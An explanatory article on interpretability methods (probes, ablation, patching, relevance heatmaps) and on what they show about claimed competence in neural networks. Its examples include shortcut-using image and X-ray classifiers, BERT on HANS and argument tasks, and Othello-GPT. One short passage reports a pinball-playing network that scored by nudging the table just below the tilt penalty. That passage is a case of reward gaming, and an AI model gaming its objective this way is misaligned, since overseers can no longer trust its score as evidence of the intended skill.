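# When looking inside a neural network confirms or overturns what its behavior suggested

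## How behavior supports a claim of competence, and what looking inside can add

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called parameters, that an automatic training process adjusts. Because nobody designs the procedure that a trained network follows, people usually judge what it can do from its answers. They say that a program that makes only legal moves knows the rules of the game, or that a chatbot that gets its sums right can add. Such a claim is called an attribution of competence because it credits a system with an ability or a mental state to explain what the system does. Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work on the inside, offers further evidence for or against these claims, because a researcher can record a network's internal states, change them, and watch what happens to the output.

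Even when a network answers correctly, it can be hard to tell what the network is able to do, as a small test in English grammar shows. A language model, a network that continues text, receives the words "The secretaries near the cars" and must continue with "have" or "has". The right verb is "have", because the subject, "secretaries", is plural. The example comes from a standard benchmark on subject-verb agreement, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran on the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

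### Same answers, different processes

If the model produces "have", it may have picked out the subject and matched the verb to it. But "cars" is plural too, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give the same answer. So would a model that matched the first noun, or one that had stored the whole sentence during training. Better test sentences can tell some of these apart:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Nearest-noun rule | First-noun rule |
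|---|---|---|---|
| The secretaries near the cars | have | have | have |
| The secretary near the cars | has | have | has |
| The athlete that the managers | like | like | likes |

Both crude rules fail somewhere in the table. The nearest-noun rule gives "have" after "The secretary near the cars", and the first-noun rule gives "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". A slightly less crude rule passes every test in the table by matching the nearest noun if the word "that" has occurred and the first noun otherwise. It fails after "The athlete that the managers like", which needs "does" next although the nearest noun is "managers". One could patch the rule again. Each new test eliminates some candidate rules, but a finite set of tests always leaves others, including a plain list of the right answers. It is also unclear when a repeatedly patched rule counts as a grasp of the grammar.

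Philosophers say that behavior underdetermines mechanism, the internal states and steps that turn an input into an output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that no behavior is by itself diagnostic of mechanism. His example is a driver, Maha, who picks up her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every street or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Failing to arrive would not show that she had no map, because construction may have closed the roads.

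Behavior is still useful evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) grant that many algorithms can solve the same task, but they object to treating behavioral and mechanistic study as opposed. A model's responses to unusual inputs and its patterns of failure can point to a particular algorithm. For example, if a model follows "The secretary near the cars" with a plural verb, researchers can look for a mechanism that matches the verb to the nearest noun.

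### Performance and competence

In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, an idealized knowledge of the grammar, from performance, what the speaker actually produces given limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates the distinction in terms that do not assume a human knower. It defines performance as how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

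Performance can differ from competence in both directions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student with bad nerves performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models apply the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. Their evidence that models can also fail despite competence includes a grammar test. Hu and Frank (2024) asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and had them reply with a 1 or a 2. They also compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two sentences, without asking the question, and this often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an additional task, and a model can fail at it even when its ordinary predictions respect the grammar.

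*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a language model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance in its replies to prompts. This distinction is convenient, but probabilities are still outputs, so measuring them gives finer behavioral evidence. A model that simply matched each verb to the nearest noun could still assign good probabilities on many sentences.

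Attributing failures to performance limits risks excusing every failure. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report an old complaint about Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance: its users invoke performance limits to protect a favored theory and rarely offer independent evidence that the limits exist. Such evidence is hard to get for people, but researchers can often check for these limits in a neural network by looking inside it.

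### Defeating a claim, and restoring it

Inferring competence from good answers is what philosophers call defeasible, because the evidence supports the conclusion but more information can still force us to give it up. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to reject the conclusion itself. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, has reason to believe that all swans are white until she sees a black one in Australia. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If Herbert, an ornithologist, tells us that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom we trust, tells us that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert may be right by accident, but his word no longer gives us a reason to believe the claim. Defeat can also be partial. The philosopher McGrath counts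 even a reduction in the support for a belief as defeat.

Suppose the claim is that a model matches verbs to their subjects. Repeated wrong verbs after "The secretary near the cars" tend to rebut it. Finding the test sentences and their answers in the training text undercuts it, because the model may have the ability but its score is no longer evidence of that. Looking inside the model can do either. If researchers found that the verb depended only on the nearest noun, this would undercut the evidence from every earlier success on sentences where the two nouns agree in number. It would also give them some reason to deny that the model has the ability. Denying it requires more support, however, because one network can contain several procedures for the same task, and a procedure it doesn't use on these sentences may operate on others.

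In Pollock's story, once Simon has discredited Herbert, the belief that all swans are white is justified again, since nothing now counts against the original observations. A network's failures can be discredited as evidence in the same way. Language models have notoriously miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", which looks like a failure to count. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that a model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. They compare the error to a limit of perception and conclude that it supports no strong inference about the model's cognitive capacities. Explaining away a failure restores a claim of competence only if there was already evidence for it. If a model has never succeeded at a task, the explanation leaves the question open unless researchers also find a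 working mechanism for the task inside the network.

Our view of what mental states are affects how far a discovery about a network's mechanism can undermine the claim that it knows or believes something. According to interpretationism, a system knows or believes something if attributing that state to it makes the best sense of its behavior. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett all defended versions of this view. On this view, a discovery about the system's internals matters only so far as it changes what we should expect the system to do.

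Internal realism, in the sense used here, holds that a mental state depends on the right internal states or processes as well as on behavior. On this view, two systems that behaved alike in every possible situation could still differ in what they know, as in Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that looks up every reply in a stored table. If internal realism is right, looking inside a system can show that an attribution of knowledge is wrong even when no behavioral test could.

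### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block carries information from one position in the text to another, so that something about "secretaries" can reach the position of "cars", where the model has to produce the verb. A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately; its individual units are what researchers usually mean by neurons. Both blocks add their results to a running total, the residual stream. For layer *i*, Arora and colleagues write this as

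r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the output of the attention block and m the output of the MLP. The numbers that the network computes along the way for a given input are its activations. From the final vector at the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

During training, a language model gets a snippet of text and predicts the next token, and then an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, this happens trillions of times. The model isn't told what a subject is, so training reinforces any method that improves its verb predictions. That includes matching the verb to the nearest noun, in sentences where this gives the right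 answer.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the subject is plural". (Some researchers also use the word for the internal pattern that represents the property.) Researchers often find features as directions in the space of activations, which are patterns across many neurons. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. This is called superposition, and it is one reason many researchers expect to learn little from inspecting single neurons. Arora and colleagues dispute this view, based on their results with verbs.

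### Probes, ablation and patching

Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behavior. "Information" has an exact meaning here, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

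H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the subject's grammatical number has an entropy of one bit. Activations carry that whole bit if they determine the number and none of it if they are unrelated to the number.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's recorded activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. To test for the number of the subject, researchers would record the activations at the last word before the verb in many sentences, label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe to predict the label. The sentences must include cases like "The secretary near the cars", or the probe might learn to detect the number of the noun closest to the verb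 instead. If the probe then succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the number of the subject in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one might work out the answer by a computation that the network never performs. This simplicity also makes failure weaker evidence than success, because the activations may contain the information in a form too complicated for the probe.

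A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might reconstruct the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent anything.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a component by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model then gets worse at choosing between "have" and "has", the component mattered for that choice. If nothing changes, the result is less clear, because another part may have the same function or take it over.

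Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. Researchers run the model on "The secretaries near the cars" and save its activations. They then run it on "The secretary near the cars", where it should favor "has", and overwrite one component's activation with the saved value. If the verb switches to "have", that component carries information that affects the verb. Repeating this for each component maps where the difference between the two inputs travels through the model. Millière and Buckner describe a related intervention from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to locate activations associated with subject-verb agreement and then altered them, which improved the model's agreement. This is much better evidence that the model uses the information in those activations than the probe alone could have given.

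### Circuits and their faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. To check a proposed circuit, Arora and colleagues ablate everything outside it, setting each outside component to its average activation, and see how much of the behavior survives. They measure behavior by the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Call this difference m. Then, averaging over the test sentences,

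faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same fraction as faithfulness, but with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. In an invented example, the full model favors "have" by 5 and the fully ablated model favors it by 1. A circuit that favors "have" by 4.6 on its own has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit favors "have" by 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

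Arora and colleagues built their circuits from 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 other pairs. About 200 MLP neurons, a tiny part of the network, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the text as two neurons.

Faithfulness is a ratio and can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of misleading sentence, with a faithfulness of 0.20 for one and 3.48 for the other. The low score means that most of the behavior lies outside the circuit. The high score means that the circuit alone produces a much stronger effect than the whole model, presumably because the omitted components reduce that effect. It is also useful to compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*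 (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. Faithfulness scores also depend on whether ablation uses zeros, averages or values from other inputs.

Even excellent scores don't show whether a circuit tracks subjects or first nouns. In the sentences modeled on "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is always the first noun, so the circuit of a network that only matched verbs to first nouns could still reach a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The scores identify the components responsible for the answer. To learn which rule those components follow, researchers have to work out what each one computes, and then try the circuit on sentences like "The athlete that the managers", where the two rules give different verbs.

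## Image and language classifiers that relied on shortcuts

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary body language, mainly from his trainer, who did not know he was giving cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst discovered the cues by changing what Hans could see and checking whether he still answered correctly, without examining the horse's brain.

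Machine-learning models can succeed at a task by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Ordinary tests tend to miss this because researchers usually take the test examples from the same collection as the training examples, so the cue is present in both.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs for testing how well programs identify objects such as horses, cars and boats. One was a deep neural network first trained on a much larger image collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarizes the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. They performed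 about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

To find out which parts of a photograph produced each answer, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes the score backward through the model, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. A neuron j hands its relevance R(j) back to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

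R(i) = Σⱼ [ z(i,j) / Σₖ z(k,j) ] · R(j)

Here z(i,j) is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically the activation of i times the weight of the connection. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 6 receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier neurons, it passes back relevances of 4 and 2. A neuron that feeds several later ones adds up the relevance it receives from each. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels sum to the original score. Coloring each pixel by its relevance gives a heatmap, in which negative values mark evidence against the class.

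A heatmap is computed from a model's internals, but it shows only which parts of the input counted toward the answer, not what the model did with them. Different methods can also give different maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied a second method, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each pixel, to a network that played the video game Breakout. Its maps were strongest around the ball rather than on it, and they gave no weight to a region that relevance propagation had marked as important. Because heatmaps can mislead, a cue found with one needs a separate test.

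For the horse photographs, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were often brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and hardly any other images did. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing this.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it labeled the edited one "horse".

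The tag could not explain all of the classifier's success, because most horse images had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of all the horse images by similarity and found four clusters in how the classifier worked. In two of them, it relied on the tag, in upright pictures in one and wide pictures in the other. In the third, it relied on hurdles and other features of riding tournaments. In the fourth, it detected a horse and rider. The claim that the classifier could recognize horses was therefore partly true, but it did so much less often than its score suggested.

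The Fisher vector classifier had a similar flaw in detecting boats. It responded mainly to water in the lower part of the picture, and it labeled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The neural network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. To compare the two models on each class, the researchers divided the average positive relevance of pixels outside the object by the average positive relevance of pixels inside it. The ratio was much lower for the neural network on most classes, so looking inside the network supported the claim that it recognized the objects.

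But the network had its own shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Manual inspection of the heatmaps for all 20 classes did not reveal this; only the automatic grouping did. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's answers.

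### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Like the earlier groups, they combined two sources for their first training set. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 at a single American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific publications and from websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even in lettering, would perfectly separate the positive cases from the negative ones.

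The networks did very well on new X-rays from the sources they were trained on, but they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Valencia data, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Those networks also did well on X-rays like their training data and poorly on X-rays from the other sources.

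The drop may have occurred only because the second test was harder, since pictures chosen for publication probably show the disease more clearly than routine X-rays. To check this, the researchers relabeled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. Simpler models did no better, although some earlier work had suggested they would be less prone to shortcuts.

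To identify the cues, DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps based on a method called expected gradients. It compares an X-ray x with reference X-rays x′, which here came from patients without COVID-19. The importance of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

where f is the network's output, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over many references and values of α. In words, the method multiplies the pixel's difference from the reference by how strongly the output responds to that pixel somewhere on the way from the reference to the X-ray.

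The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the picture, the edges of the image, and the outline of the heart. In a separate analysis, the researchers trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also changed the side markers and the image borders. The data therefore contained both real signs of the disease and shortcuts.

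As with the horse tag, the researchers tested the suspected cues by editing images. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies them by about a million. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, none lowered the positive image's log odds by more, and only four raised the negative image's by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive ones, also made the network more confident of COVID-19.

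Testing at other hospitals could still miss some shortcuts. Networks can tell a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam from an image, and DeGrave and colleagues found that this ability carries over to new hospitals. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a network could use it and still pass the external test. Patient positioning, which their own networks used, did carry over. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of the disease. This estimate depends on how much of the half that held up at other hospitals they attribute to shortcuts, which they did not measure directly.

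X-ray classifiers used shortcuts before the pandemic. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested pneumonia detection across three hospital systems. DeGrave and colleagues cite that study for the finding that models can use differences in the text on X-rays. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone relies on a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that can detect only one kind of cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If such a classifier separates positive from negative cases better than chance, a shortcut is available. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Those three datasets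 could still contain shortcuts that the classifiers can't detect.

### Models trained without labels

The horse and X-ray classifiers trained on labeled examples, but unsupervised models, which learn patterns from data without labels, can also rely on the wrong cues. In anomaly detection, for example, a model learns what normal images look like and flags unusual ones. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with human annotations that marked the anomaly pixel by pixel. Every model in the study sometimes flagged an image correctly because of pixels outside the real defect. Each did so in its own way, which is presumably why combining several models reduced the problem.

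*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used heatmaps based on relevance propagation and found that shortcuts are widespread in unsupervised learning. Developers often build many applications on one unsupervised model. If that model ignores a relevant property and represents an irrelevant one, each application may inherit the fault, even those whose own training data contain no shortcut.

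### Language tests with the cue removed

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied the best-known shortcuts in language models. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. That assumption fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

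MNLI, a standard training set for the task, encourages the assumption. It contains 2,158 examples in which the premise includes every word of the hypothesis and implies it, but only 261 in which the premise includes every word and does not imply it. McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote templates for a new test of 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Each pair tests one of three crude rules, which gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

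They ran it on four models, including BERT, a transformer from 2018 that was then among the best. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the new one, where guessing would give 50%, it nearly always answered that the implication held:

| Crude rule: the premise implies… | Example in which the rule fails | BERT, rule gives right answer | BERT, rule gives wrong answer | Same, after retraining |
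|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% | 100% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% | 100% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers added 30,000 examples of the same kinds to the training set, about 8% of its original size. BERT then made almost no mistakes on the new test, and its MNLI score stayed at 84%. The original failure was therefore not due to a limit on what this kind of network could learn. BERT had probably already learned some of the necessary grammar. Other work had found that it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor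 saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues suggest that the original training data did little to teach BERT to use its knowledge of grammar for inference.

Retraining could also replace one shortcut with another. In one variant, the researchers trained BERT without the passive sentences in which the implication held, but kept those in which it did not. BERT then got all of the omitted sentences wrong, presumably because it had learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. When they left out the other kind instead, BERT got all of those wrong too. A perfect score on a repaired test can be as misleading as the original score if the training data covered every template in the test.

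### Arguments without the argument

BERT's success at a harder task, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, collapsed more completely. In this task, a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two further statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" comes with the reason "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

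The original paper, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), reported that a language model that scored only word sequences did no better than chance on the test, and presented this as a sign that the task could not be solved just by looking at the words. BERT later reached 77% in its best run, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao doubted that BERT knew enough about the world to score this high, and looked for cues in the wording.

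"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" defines two measures of how useful a word is as a cue. Coverage is the share of items in which the word occurs in only one of the two warrants. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. "Not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, so a model that always chose the warrant with "not" would beat chance on most of the dataset. Many other words were weaker cues.

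Niven and Kao then withheld the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the warrants alone, which left no argument to understand. Its best run reached 71%, and its median over 20 runs was 67.5%, compared with 71.2% with the full argument. (They call these "probing experiments", but they changed the inputs and did not train probes on activations.) Adding back only the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding back only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for all of BERT's best score of 77% with the full argument. This sum is only suggestive, because gains from separate training runs need not add, but a better test settled the matter.

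They made a second copy of each test item with the claim negated. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google becomes the right warrant. Each warrant is right in one copy and wrong in the other, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is right. BERT, trained on the original items, fell to 50% on average, the same as guessing, and 53% in its best run.

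In both language studies, researchers used altered test sets to overturn what the original scores suggested, without inspecting the models' activations. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that observing outputs is not enough, since the horse tag went unnoticed for so long. McCoy's and Niven's results weaken that argument, because both teams exposed a shortcut from behavior once they suspected a cue. In the image cases, that suspicion came from heatmaps. Nobody had thought to remove a tag or change the padding before seeing which pixels mattered.

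### What a shortcut defeats

A test score is evidence of a competence only to the extent that a model without that competence would be less likely to get that score. Finding a shortcut therefore weakens the evidence. BERT scored 71% without seeing the arguments, so its score of 77% with them was weak evidence that it could follow the arguments.

A model that relies on a shortcut may or may not be reliable elsewhere. The X-ray networks lost half their performance in new hospitals, so the claim that they would work there was wrong. But a classifier that detects boats by the water under them will do well wherever people photograph boats on water, and a diagnostic network that relies on patient positioning may pass a test at a second hospital. A model can therefore be reliable under particular conditions without understanding the task.

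Showing that a model lacks understanding takes more evidence than showing that it relied on a shortcut. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Its fall to chance on a balanced test rebuts the claim that their trained model chose warrants by following arguments. But they trained it on only 1,210 examples, and the result can't be extended to BERT's abilities in general, let alone to the much stronger language models that came later. Lapuschkin and colleagues call it obvious that the horse classifier does not understand the concept of a horse. This is less obvious for the pictures in which, according to their own clusters, it did respond to the animal, though "understand" may be too strong a word even there.

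A shortcut can be seen as competence at a different task. Hans was bad at arithmetic but very good at reading people. The horse classifier's training did not distinguish finding horses from finding pictures labeled "horse", and the tag was a good clue for the second task. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe another case, a network that played a video version of pinball better than human players. Its heatmaps gave no weight to the flippers, which a player normally uses to keep the ball in play. The network scored by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty, so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch. This was excellent play judged by points, but the same nudging would probably end the game on a real machine.

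The reply is right that the evidence often calls for a better description of what a system can do. For example, "nudges the ball over a switch" is more accurate than "plays pinball like a person". But the new description attributes a different ability to the system, so it doesn't show that the original description was correct. Similarly, a hospital that buys a COVID-19 detector doesn't benefit from learning that it is excellent at detecting side markers on X-rays.

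Another reply is that people who understand English use shortcuts too, so an occasional shortcut doesn't rule out understanding. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's school of computer science, made the comparison with people when it announced the X-ray results. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered that Jerry had played the violin.

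People also found the HANS test hard, but probably not because they followed the crude rules. Paid volunteers got 76% right, well below the 92% that earlier researchers had measured on ordinary MNLI examples. But their accuracy was nearly the same whether the implication held (75%) or not (77%), whereas BERT's fell from at least 95% when it held to 16% or less when it did not. Three linguists who took a smaller version scored 97%. People may well use water to help them spot a boat, but they have other ways to recognize one on dry land. Several rough cues can even add up to a dependable ability, as some researchers think happens when language models do arithmetic. The Fisher vector classifier had too few other cues to use when the water was missing.

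## A transformer that tracks an Othello board

Looking inside a network can also add evidence for an ability that its answers left uncertain. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. It nearly always predicts legal moves. It could do this by learning which moves tend to follow which, much as the horse classifier learned that a tag goes with a label, or by working out from the list where the discs are.

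Saying that the network tracks the board can mean that it represents the board, so that researchers can read the state of every square from its activations. It can also mean that the network uses this representation to predict moves, or that it has learned the rules and would find the legal moves in any position, however unusual. A probe can support the claim that the network represents the board, but only an intervention can show that it uses the representation. Showing that it has learned the rules also requires evidence from positions unlike those in its training data.

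### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two discs of each color in the center, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the same color. The trapped discs then change color. A player who has no legal move misses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move. The player with more discs wins.

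For example, Black can open on C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and the black disc on E5. D5 turns black. White now has a single disc, on E4, and three legal moves: C4, C6 and E6. The list of moves so far contains only "C5", but White needs to know that D5 is now black to find the move on C6. Later in the game, a disc may change color many times, so it may no longer belong to the player who placed it.

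Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the center. The input did not state that there was a board, or that C4 is next to C5. One version learned from about 110,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Most later work uses the random-game version, called "Othello-GPT" below.

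Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games, leaving out the quarter of all possible games that open on C5. Its error rate on test games with that opening was still only 0.02%. The network therefore wasn't repeating memorized games, though it could still have been relying on simpler statistics rather than tracking the board.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They began with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and choose the answer with the highest sum. These were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for linear probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer.

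A probe this powerful might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. An untrained network can test this, because its activations also carry some information about the moves. On that network, the nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so the probe alone doesn't explain the result, and training made the board much easier to extract.

The researchers then tested whether the network uses the board. They picked a square, such as D5 in the game above, and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported a different color for it:

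x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers then let the network finish its computation. If D5 turns from black back to white, White's legal moves change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A network that uses the board should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5, even though the list of moves it received as input is the same.

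Li and colleagues tested this edit on 1,000 boards that can occur in play and 1,000 that can't. For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions and counted each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. The average was 0.12 errors for the possible boards and 0.06 for the impossible ones. Without the edit, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. Each wrong prediction also leaves out a legal move and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 is about one wrong prediction in every 17 boards. The impossible boards matter most because the network could not have learned which moves follow them from any game in its training data.

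Editing the activations at a single layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers still used earlier information and partly undid the change. Editing them at five successive layers worked best.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong property. Othello-GPT doesn't sort discs into black and white. It sorts them into those that belong to the player about to move ("mine") and those that belong to the opponent ("yours"). They trained linear probes for these categories and compared them with the earlier kinds:

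| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in a game gives 61.8%.

A linear probe can't recover a disc's color from this code. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when s·t = 1. A linear probe with only s and t as inputs would need weights a and b and a constant c such that as + bt + c is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Black discs require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to c > 0. White discs require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to c < 0. Both can't hold, so no such weights exist.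 A nonlinear probe can multiply s and t, which is why it succeeded and the linear one failed.

The new code also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions their probes had found at one layer and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes did no better than guessing, so that layer doesn't seem to hold a second linear copy of the board.

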